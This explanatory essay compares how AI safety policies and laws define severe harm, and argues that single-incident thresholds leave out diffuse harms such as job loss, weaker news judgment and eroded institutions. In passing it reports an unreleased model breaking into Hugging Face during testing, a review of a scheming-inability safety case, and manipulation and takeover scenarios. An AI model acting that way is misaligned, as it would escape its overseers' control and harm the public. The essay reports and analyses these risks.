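# Scoring diffuse societal harm alongside discrete catastrophe in AI risk frameworks

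## Discrete and diffuse harm

Companies, legislatures and governments use AI risk frameworks to decide which harms from artificial intelligence are bad enough to demand action. These frameworks include laws, frontier safety policies (the rules an AI company publishes for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models) and risk registers (the lists on which a government scores national risks for likelihood and impact). Most of them measure severe harm in deaths or money, and many cover only the harm from a single incident. Under the newest US state laws, a cyberattack that killed 60 people would count if an AI model carried it out without human oversight, but the loss of a million jobs to automation would not.

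Under California's law, a risk is catastrophic only if more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, could arise "from a single incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm summary, describes the New York and Illinois definitions as virtually identical. These definitions can cover a discrete harm such as a cyberattack, which has a date, a place and losses that someone can count. They leave out diffuse harms such as job losses, which are spread over many people and much time, with many causes and no single event. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a public database that rates reported AI incidents for severity, has the same gap. It carries a warning that it scores incidents one at a time and so misses diffuse harms, with labor displacement as the example.

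If a framework gives the lost jobs no score, its users cannot judge whether the job losses are worse than the attack, about as bad, or trivial by comparison. This is a problem even for users who don't believe that jobs matter more than lives.

### The vocabulary of severity

UNDRR's *Hazard*, a glossary entry from the United Nations disaster office, defines a hazard as any "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause damage, including social and economic disruption as well as deaths and lost property. So disaster planning's basic definition of a hazard does not require an event. People introduce that restriction later, when they choose how to score hazards.

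Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, and likelihood is how probable it is. Assessors usually estimate the two separately and then combine them. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, does this with a grid. Each risk gets a code made of one severity category and one probability level, so "3D" means marginal severity with a remote probability, according to slides from the defense industry association NDIA. The standard defines probability as the likelihood that a mishap will occur. This definition suits crashes and explosions much better than a slow loss of trust in the courts, because that loss may already be under way and people want to know how far it will go. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* sets aside the usual probabilistic assessment for its long-term risks for roughly this reason, stating that their "systemic and enduring nature" makes the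 method less effective.

A severity scale is an ordered set of levels, from negligible to catastrophic. An anchor is the number or description that defines one level for one kind of harm. A threshold is a value at which the treatment of a harm changes. For example, California sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths.

Readers learn very little from a severity label until they look up its anchor. In the military standard, as another set of NDIA slides reproduces it, "catastrophic" begins at a single death or a financial loss above $10 million. California's law uses the same word for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, reserves it for risks that affect around a tenth of the world's population. A kind of harm that has no anchor gets no level, which in practice tends to have the same effect as a score of zero.

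### Five features of diffuse harm

The term "diffuse" covers five properties: no single event, many people each harmed a little, slow build-up, many causes, and no natural unit. They often occur together, but each can occur alone, and each makes a different part of an ordinary severity scale fail.

Diffuse harm may occur without a distinct harmful event. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading and contains nothing that a content rule forbids. Over many sessions, the replies may still make other readings harder to consider. This is an illustration, not a finding about real users, but it shows how a sequence of replies could cause harm even if a reviewer found nothing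 wrong with any of them. Li and colleagues call this blind spot "trajectory neglect". They also argue that accumulation is more than a count of small failures, since the same actions can have different consequences in a different order. If that is right, adding up scores for individual incidents cannot give the total harm.

Harm from frequent small events is different from diffuse harm and easier to measure. UNDRR's *Extensive disaster risk* (2017) defines this class of risk as low-severity, high-frequency events, such as recurring local floods. Each flood has a date and a repair bill, so the losses can be added up.

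Harm that is small for each of many people can also happen quickly. A data breach can expose a hundred million accounts in one night, yet most of the owners may have to do nothing more than change a password. But a harm that is small on average may not be small for each person. Li and colleagues point to research on adolescents in which the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. The average across such a group would look mild but would describe almost nobody in it.

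The main problem with slow build-up is that it makes the baseline hard to estimate, meaning what would have happened without the cause under assessment. The baseline is obvious after one day but a guess after eight years, since wages, schools, governments and habits would have changed anyway. Slow harm can still be countable. Asbestos takes decades to kill, but doctors can count the deaths and often identify the employer.

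When a harm has many causes, it is hard to say who or what did it. The UK Supreme Court faced this problem in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a dispute over insurance for businesses that closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Removing any single case of the disease would not have changed the government's decision to restrict trade. The insurers argued that one event can cause another only if the second would not have happened without the first. The court rejected that test for this situation and held that all the cases up to the date of a restriction were equally effective causes of it, although none was necessary or sufficient alone.

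That reasoning is less useful for AI than it might seem, because the infections were all of one kind, whereas a diffuse AI harm has causes of different kinds. Cause and effect can also run in both directions. If a person grows isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be adding to the isolation, the isolation may be leading the person to use the chatbot, or both.

The last feature, the lack of a natural unit, is the most awkward for anyone building a scale. Trust has no unit comparable to deaths, dollars or jobs. Jun-E Tan, in a blog post for the London School of Economics, starts from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's division of AI harms into individual, collective and societal. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of individual harms across a group with something in common. Societal harm goes beyond both, as when AI damages the democratic process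 or the rule of law. Tan draws society as a network, with individual and collective harm in the dots and societal harm in the lines between them. Two people can lose their connection even if no AI system has wronged either of them, for instance when recommendation systems give them different pictures of the world. If Tan is right, even a careful count of harmed people would miss the societal harm.

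### Terms that are easily confused with it

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls harm tangible when it is observable, verifiable and definitive, and intangible when nobody can observe it directly or it has no material or physical effect. This distinction is separate from whether harm is discrete or diffuse. An app that shows one patient's diagnosis to a stranger does intangible harm that is discrete, because it happens at a known time to a known person, while a million lost jobs are tangible and diffuse.

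"Chronic risk" is a term from British emergency planning. The Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the UK's National Risk Register, limits the register to acute risks, which are discrete events requiring an emergency response. The UK Government separately analyzes 26 chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, community, way of life or national security. Antimicrobial resistance is a typical example, and the list also includes the impacts of AI and disinformation, as well as changes in the nature of terrorism. Terrorist attacks are discrete events, but "chronic" describes how long a problem lasts and what sort of planning it needs, so a chronic problem can do its damage through a series of separate events. It can also make a later emergency more likely or more serious, which is one reason not to assume that slow harm is mild.

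In a cascading failure, one breakdown sets off others in connected systems. A fault on a power grid stops the water pumps, and hospitals that depend on the water then have to close. The damage has a starting point and usually unfolds over hours or days, but it looks diffuse because it may reach millions of people who live far from the fault.

"Systemic risk" is the loosest of these terms. Grey and Segerie use it for threats that no single actor intended and that emerge when AI becomes part of large social, economic and political systems, such as the concentration of power in a few hands. Their category also includes mass unemployment and cascading infrastructure failures, so it groups risks by where they come from rather than by whether the harm is discrete or diffuse. Diffuse harm can also be deliberate, as when a government spends years flooding the press with fabricated stories. Financial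 regulators and EU law each define "systemic risk" in their own way.

### Four invented test cases

People can easily agree on definitions like these but still find them hard to apply, so it helps to score fixed examples. The four cases below are invented and are not forecasts.

- Case A: An AI model acting without human oversight carries out one cyberattack. Sixty people die, and the damage to property comes to $2 billion.
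- Case B: Automation puts one million workers out of a job, and each stays out of work for a year. The layoffs come from thousands of employers over several years.
- Case C: The share of adults who can tell true news reports from false ones falls by ten percentage points in five years.
- Case D: Over eight years, a country's courts and press lose their independence, with no single breach that anyone could call the turning point.

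| Feature | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single event | absent | present | present | present |
| Many people, each harmed a little | absent | half present | present | half present |
| Slow build-up | absent | present | present | present |
| Many causes | absent | present | present | present |
| No natural unit | absent | absent | present | present |

Case A is the reference point. It lacks "many causes" only by the usual standards of accident investigation. Somebody chose to run the model and somebody else left a system unpatched, but an investigator could still write down the chain of causes.

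Case B is less diffuse than it first looks, because a year without a job is a significant harm to each worker. The harm is also easy to count, as a million years of lost work. Frameworks that leave out Case B therefore do so because they require an event or cover only certain kinds of loss, not because the harm can't be counted.

Case C also has a number, but it measures the loss of an ability rather than the resulting damage. In a country with 50 million adults, five million fewer people can tell true reports from false ones. The harm depends on what they then believe and do. Some will refuse a vaccine or lose their savings, but most will presumably suffer no traceable harm.

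In Case D there is nothing to count at first. A few judges and reporters may lose their careers, a large harm to them, while the rest of the population notices little on any given day. As Tan's lines describe, much of the loss is that citizens lose their reason to expect a fair hearing or to believe a report about a minister.

None of the cases specifies a country, which matters a good deal for some methods because a million jobs is a far larger share of the workforce in Portugal than in the United States.

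### Pandemics and long frauds

Some harms are neither clearly discrete nor clearly diffuse. A pandemic has a single pathogen as its cause and a countable death toll, but it consists of a very large number of separate infections over months or years. *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, from Dominica's Office of Disaster Management, presents UN terminology that lists epidemic disease as an example of a slow-onset disaster, alongside drought and sea-level rise.

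In a 2021 insurance case, the UK Supreme Court had to decide what counted as a single "occurrence" of a disease, because payouts depended on it. Many of the policies covered losses from any occurrence of a notifiable disease within a set distance of the business, typically 25 miles. The court held that each person's illness was a separate occurrence, so one pandemic counted as many occurrences.

Three years later the Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion about the same outbreak. 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024), a barristers' account of the case, explains that the insurer Covéa had paid claims from children's nurseries that closed on 20 March 2020. Covéa had reinsurance for losses above £10 million arising from "one catastrophe" and wanted to claim for the closures together. The reinsurers objected that a catastrophe is sudden and violent and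 that Covid-19 was merely an ongoing state of affairs, but they lost. According to the law report in Estates Gazette, the trial judge had found that the outbreak could fairly count as a "coherent and discrete happening", and the appeal judges let that finding stand.

The two rulings are consistent because the contracts used different words. The business policies depended on each "occurrence" of a disease, while the reinsurance treaty grouped all the losses that arose from one "catastrophe". The same outbreak therefore counted as many occurrences under the policies but one catastrophe under the treaty. A drafter who writes "incident" into an AI law is making the same kind of choice, perhaps without noticing.

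Long frauds can also combine features of discrete and diffuse harm. According to the Justice Department, Bernard Madoff stole from the clients of his investment firm for decades. The fund that compensates his victims has paid 40,930 of them in 127 countries, and the department notes that most were small investors who lost less than $500,000. The fraud looks discrete because one man and one firm were responsible and the losses can be measured in dollars. But it built up slowly, its victims were scattered across the world, and there was no obvious single event until the firm collapsed.

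California's wording would be hard to apply to an AI system that ran such a scheme without human oversight. The law lists theft by false pretense as relevant conduct. It defines twelve terms, including "critical safety incident", but not "incident" by itself. A court might treat the whole scheme as one incident or each theft as a separate one, and because the threshold is $1 billion, that choice could determine whether the law applies.

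## What company policies and AI laws count as severe harm

Frontier safety policies are meant to take effect before anyone gets hurt. A company defines severe harm, picks the model capabilities that could lead to it, and sets the level of each capability at which it must add safeguards. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI decided that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identifies Astra as the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

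If a harm falls outside a policy's definition of severe harm, the company has no reason under the policy to test for it. The exact wording therefore matters, and different wordings exclude different kinds of diffuse harm.

### Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's main safety policy, defines severe harm in a footnote as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

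The footnote could cover diffuse harm. It has no single-incident rule, and "economic damage" is broader than damage to property, so lost wages could count. Case B, in which a million workers each lose a year of work, would probably still miss the $200 billion threshold, because each lost year would have to cost $200,000. Four million workers who lost $50,000 each would reach it.

The harder test comes afterwards. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

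- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario leads to harm on the scale of the footnote.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors by using the tools of about 2021 without frontier AI.
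- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm immediately once the outcome occurs, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The fifth criterion is the most obvious obstacle to including slow harm. Taken together, layoffs spread over several years are not instantaneous, and governments have imperfect remedies such as retraining and unemployment insurance. Even a much larger version of Case B would therefore probably fail this criterion.

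Because of the "or", a slow harm can still pass if nobody can repair it. Case D, in which a country's courts and press lose their independence, is a reasonable candidate because the judges and reporters who would normally expose and correct such damage have lost the power to do so. But it fails on severity, since there is no accepted way to express the loss in deaths or dollars. Case C, the fall in people's ability to recognize true news, has the same problem.

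The "measurable" criterion excludes less than its name suggests, because it requires a test of the model's capability but not a measurement of the resulting harm. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, even though it describes the possible consequences as hard to predict. One version of the Critical threshold is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI worries that new risks would then appear faster than its oversight could handle, but it gives no estimate of deaths or losses.

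OpenAI tracks self-improvement without a direct count of the harm it could cause, so the lack of such a count is not a sufficient reason to leave out societal harms. OpenAI might reply that losing control of an AI system could plainly kill thousands of people, whereas the path from persuasive chatbots to thousands of deaths is much less clear. That distinction is fair, but it is about severity and plausibility, not whether the harm can be counted directly.

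### The removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates that version to 18 December 2023. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the second version, in April 2025.

OpenAI gave two reasons for excluding persuasion risks from its framework. The first was that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The second was that the framework covers only risks that meet its specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion. OpenAI did not specify which criterion they fail, but its explanation refers to the footnote on severe harm, so it probably meant the size of the harm.

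OpenAI could have put persuasion on the framework's list of "Research Categories", which covers capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. It put nuclear and radiological risks there but left persuasion off that list too, which suggests that a temporary lack of evidence was not its only reason for excluding persuasion.

The first reason makes sense as a point about remedies, since no single company can restore public trust in the news. But it is a weak reason for leaving a harm out of the scoring, because OpenAI tracks other risks that also need help from society. For example, one of its safeguard guidelines for Critical biological capability is to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

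OpenAI removed its capability threshold for persuasion, a level at which it would have to add safeguards before it could release a model, but it still addresses persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, bars the use of its products to manipulate political views. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, also lists restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, as well as investigations of influence operations. The company also supported state bills on labeling the origin of AI-generated content.

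The same revision removed the "low" and "medium" levels, because OpenAI had found they played no part in its operations. The two remaining levels, High and Critical, both depend on the definition of severe harm, so the scale has no level for a moderate societal harm.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI is revising the framework again. It announced on 18 August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company made the decision because Astra seemed close to the Critical cybersecurity threshold and another unreleased model, during testing, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

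OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. It was still applying the existing thresholds to Astra on 1 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, offers initial guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and says the company is "working on a framework to codify these practices".

Nothing in the stated reasons suggests that persuasion or other societal harms will return. OpenAI's post on the day of the announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, groups the new safeguards under secure research environments, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and alignment research. Constantin reports that the new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. That speed is useful for catching a model breaking out of a test environment, but it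 would not help anyone notice a loss of public judgment over five years.

### The single-incident rule

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the company's own policy, the Preparedness Framework. It explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the two documents operate together.

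In the newer document, severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of "property damages or losses", "arising from a single incident". If "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, the bar in OpenAI's older policy is at least 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for money. Each pairing of deaths with dollars also implies an exchange rate between them. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because it wrote one to express its own priorities and the other to satisfy regulators.

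The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, which counts only property damage toward the $1 billion. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law follow the same pattern.

These laws would exclude job losses even without the single-incident rule, which people often blame for the omission, because of the kind of loss they count. Suppose one enormous employer replaced a million workers with AI on a single morning. A court might well call that one incident, but the workers would have lost future wages, which are not property in the ordinary sense. To cover Case B, legislators would therefore have to widen the kind of loss that counts as well as remove the words "single incident" from the statutes.

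Counting lost wages but keeping the single-incident rule would not be enough either. Case B would easily pass the money test, since $1 billion is only $1,000 for each of a million workers, but it would fail the single-incident rule because the layoffs come from thousands of employers over several years.

OpenAI's wording is slightly looser than the statutes' because it introduces the 50 deaths and $1 billion with the word "including", which leaves room for the company to count other harms as severe. In the phrase "property damages or losses", "losses" probably means lost property rather than lost income, since OpenAI wrote the document to comply with California's law.

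Oversight after a model's release also depends on incidents. When OpenAI learns of a possible safety incident from automated monitoring, employees, users or the press, its staff assess whether "the event" qualifies, how severe it is and whether they must report it to the authorities, then look for a root cause. This process is reasonable for a cyberattack, but in Case C there would be no event to report, and the harm would have many causes rather than a single root cause.

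### Definitions without numbers

Anthropic and Google define severe harm without a number. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, catastrophic risk covers the gravest harms that advanced AI could do, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". According to a footnote, Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and handles the thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

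This definition covers diffuse harm more easily than the other companies' definitions do. Its wording doesn't require an event, a death toll or a sum of money, so it could include the collapse of a financial system or an international order over many years. The words "fundamental" and "global" limit its scope. Case D happens in one country, so it would probably not qualify. If the courts and press of many large democracies failed in the same way, that harm would be hard to exclude under the definition's plain meaning.

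Anthropic's capability thresholds are narrower than its definition of catastrophic risk. They cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The research threshold comes closest to covering a societal harm, since fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". But this concerns only rapid disruptions, and for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research itself. A slow destabilization could therefore meet the definition without any capability test for it.

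Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons does include a comparison of size, covering weapons that could cause events with consequences at least as bad as those of Covid-19. The comparison is to consequences in general, which for Covid included closed schools and lost work as well as deaths. A company can therefore define a level of harm by comparison with a well-known case without measuring it in a single unit, although readers will disagree about how bad Covid was.

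Anthropic's policy also states that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns." The Usage Policy sets rules for what customers may do with Anthropic's models. Both the rules and the research could be valuable, but the quoted sentence sets no level of societal harm at which Anthropic would have to change its plans.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses two levels of harm, "severe" and "significant", but defines neither word, even in its glossary of several pages. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, apply to severe harm. A newer set, called Tracked Capability Levels, applies to harm that is significant but less than severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the lower tier as a way to manage risks earlier. But it criticizes Google for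 not explaining what separates a significant risk from a severe one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where that is nearly the only difference between the two levels.

The vagueness is partly a matter of principle. DeepMind researchers wrote in 2025 that whether a given harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but for society. This has some appeal, since few people would want a company to settle alone how many lost jobs equal a disaster, but the company still has to decide whether to release its model.

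*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a three-month review by six outside reviewers. They examined a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The reviewers objected that DeepMind never defined severe harm in the argument. They accepted that society has no consensus on the term, but thought DeepMind was therefore responsible for specifying the scale of harm it meant.

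The reviewers then had to supply their own definition. Drawing on earlier literature, they chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, again "arising from a single incident". This removed the vagueness but left out diffuse harm. DeepMind's own loose description would not have covered diffuse harm much better, because it also refers to "incidents" consequential enough to harm humanity significantly.

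A numerical threshold lets readers check whether an example counts as severe harm, as the reviewers' own examples show. The reviewers wanted to show that people can cause severe harm by accident, without much skill at hiding what they do. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, which clearly meets the reviewers' threshold. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. That is less than half the threshold, so by the reviewers' definition it was not a severe harm.

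### The EU AI Act and harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has the widest definition of the laws discussed here. Its term, "systemic risk", covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, and the harm need not come from a single incident. The harm must come from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models and be able to spread widely, but the definition does not automatically exclude lost jobs, worse public knowledge or weaker courts.

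The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, makes this broad idea more specific by naming four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but they have more discretion there. Of the four, only manipulation is mainly about damage to society.

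OpenAI lists harmful manipulation among its four categories of systemic risk. This returned a version of persuasion to OpenAI's documents a year after the company stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI describes the category as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference, and coordinated campaigns that undermine democratic processes.

OpenAI's manipulation category does not yet contain anything that could produce a score. For each of the other three risks, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm and provides a table of three tiers. It provides no table for manipulation, where it says its approach "remains exploratory". That cannot fully explain the missing table, because OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and published them anyway.

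OpenAI also argues that many manipulation risks are best handled by monitoring after release rather than by testing beforehand. This is partly persuasive. A laboratory test can show whether a model changes someone's mind in one conversation, but an influence operation also depends on who runs it, how many accounts they have and whether anyone believes them. Monitoring is more likely to reveal those things. But OpenAI would still need to decide how much manipulation is too much, which monitoring alone cannot settle.

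Google DeepMind has gone further and set an exploratory threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specified high-stakes contexts, so that additional harm on a severe scale can reasonably be expected. It measures "additional" against a world without generative AI. The change can happen "over the course of interactions with the model", so the threshold does not depend on a single reply or event.

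Google DeepMind (2026) also describes experiments that test for manipulation. Researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to explicit steering by an AI model, non-explicit steering, or a baseline without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behavior. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devoted about eleven pages to assessing its new model against the manipulation level, more than it gave to the equivalent assessments for weapons or cyberattacks. These tests suggest that persuasion can be measured well enough to include in a safety policy.

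Google DeepMind also considers how fast harm unfolds, but at a different point than OpenAI does. It uses the threshold to recommend how well a company should protect a model from theft, and it cites the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and the possibility of social defenses as reasons against costly security. Slow harm therefore counts, but it justifies less protection. This makes no visible difference at present, because Google recommends the same security level for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks.

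The more important limit is that Google treats manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. If people got worse at recognizing true news because millions of them relied on chatbots that make ordinary mistakes, the manipulation level would not cover it, because no threat actor was involved. Many diffuse harms come from such mistakes or from many systems interacting. As the external reviewers point out, DeepMind has discussed both elsewhere, calling the second kind "structural" risks, but its safety framework has no separate category for either.

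### The rules applied to the four cases

The table compares the wording of each text. California's row also stands for New York and Illinois.

| Text | Threshold | Unit | Single-incident rule | Societal harms named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | People; economic damage | No, but harm must be instantaneous or irremediable | None tracked; persuasion handled elsewhere |
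| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | People; property damages or losses | Yes, for the numerical examples | Influence operations, election interference, undermined democratic processes |
| Anthropic | "Most severe potential harms" | None | No | Destabilized global systems; disrupted balance of power |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, undefined | None | No | Manipulation of beliefs and behavior |
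| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | People; property damage | Yes | None in the definition |
| EU AI Act | Serious effects, without a number | None | No | Fundamental rights; society as a whole |

The next table shows whether each case would count. The answers are interpretations of the definitions, and a company's lawyers or a court might disagree with some of them.

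| Text | Case A: cyberattack | Case B: lost jobs | Case C: worse judgment of news | Case D: weaker courts and press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No, too small | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Probably not | Only through manipulation | Only through manipulation |
| Anthropic | No, too small | No | Probably not | Probably not, one country |
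| Google DeepMind | Unclear | No | Only through misuse | Only through misuse |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Case A suggests that company policies do not simply favor sudden disasters. Sixty deaths and $2 billion of damage would be a national tragedy, but the harm would not count as severe because it is far below OpenAI's older threshold and does not destabilize any global system. A model able to carry out the attack might still cross a cybersecurity threshold, because OpenAI sets those by capability. Under the external reviewers' definition, the harm would count as severe because of its cost, though its death toll would be too low to qualify.

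Case B does worst, although its harm is easy to count. None of the company policies names unemployment among the harms it tests for.

How cases C and D are classified depends partly on whether somebody meant to cause the harm. If a government used a model to flood the country with false stories about its judges, OpenAI's newer framework and Google's would both at least include that type of harm. If the same loss of trust came from many ordinary uses of AI, with nobody trying to deceive anyone, neither framework's manipulation category would apply. The EU definition could still cover it, but only if someone could show that the capabilities of the most powerful models caused the loss, rather than social media, local politics or older technology.

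## Whether slow harm can be as severe as a sudden catastrophe

The single-incident rule would matter little if slow harm could never become as bad as a sudden catastrophe. AI laws and safety policies would then miss only less severe harms, which labor law, media regulation and ordinary politics might handle well enough.

The argument that slow harm can become that bad has four steps:

1. Small harms from AI add up over time.
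2. As they add up, they weaken the institutions that would normally correct them, such as courts, newspapers, unions and elections.
3. Past some point, the weakened society can no longer recover.
4. The result can be as bad as the aftermath of a sudden catastrophe.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that support for one step in an AI disaster scenario does not automatically support the whole chain. The same is true of slow harm, where each step needs its own evidence. Few people dispute that small harms can add up, but there is much more disagreement about whether recovery ever becomes impossible.

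### Accumulative existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover. The philosopher Toby Ord treats such a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that together are bad. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this view is incomplete.

She calls a risk decisive if it could cause the catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that seizes the world's resources for a goal of its own. A risk is accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience (its ability to absorb a shock and recover) until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

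Her main example is a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", which takes place in 2040. The letters stand for the problems that have built up by then:

- **Manipulation:** deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity:** criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and people can no longer tell whether a message is genuine.
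- **Surveillance and erosion of trust:** citizens censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching.
- **Economic destabilization:** automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.
- **Rights infringement:** AI systems profile people unfairly, and privacy has largely gone.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People who stopped trusting official information years earlier do not cooperate with efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

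The scenario therefore still depends on a large, discrete event. Blackouts on three continents would probably meet every numerical threshold in the company policies and state laws. The slow harms matter because they turn a disaster into a permanent collapse. A safety policy that prevented this cyberattack would leave society just as fragile when the next shock came.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid is mixed evidence, though. It shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

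Her distinction also appears in Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, which uses it to argue that a prominent model of how humanity might survive AI leaves out accumulative mechanisms.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a route to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. They argue that markets and governments serve people partly because these systems depend on people. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit summarizes the argument by saying that humans are "extremely useful" to these systems, which will serve humans less well once human thinking stops being useful.

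About 60% of US GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A café's customers can afford coffee because somebody pays them to work. If AI did most of the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers, officials and voluntary obedience to the law. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government to today's "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to citizens because they rely less on taxing them. Even the harshest governments have so far needed human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. AI could remove that limit as well, so the oil states show that governments can become less responsive when they need citizens less, but not what happens when governments barely need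 them.

Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, whereas AI systems could keep spreading it.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose to a rival that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind other countries. The losses of human control also reinforce one another, for example when companies use their profits from automation to lobby against limits on it.

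Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Economic growth could hide relative disempowerment for a long time.

### Adaptation and resistance

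Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work, whereas earlier machines replaced narrow tasks. Societies adapted when machines took over weaving and washing, and workers moved into other jobs. Someone using a calculator still has to know what to calculate, but AI can increasingly do that part too.

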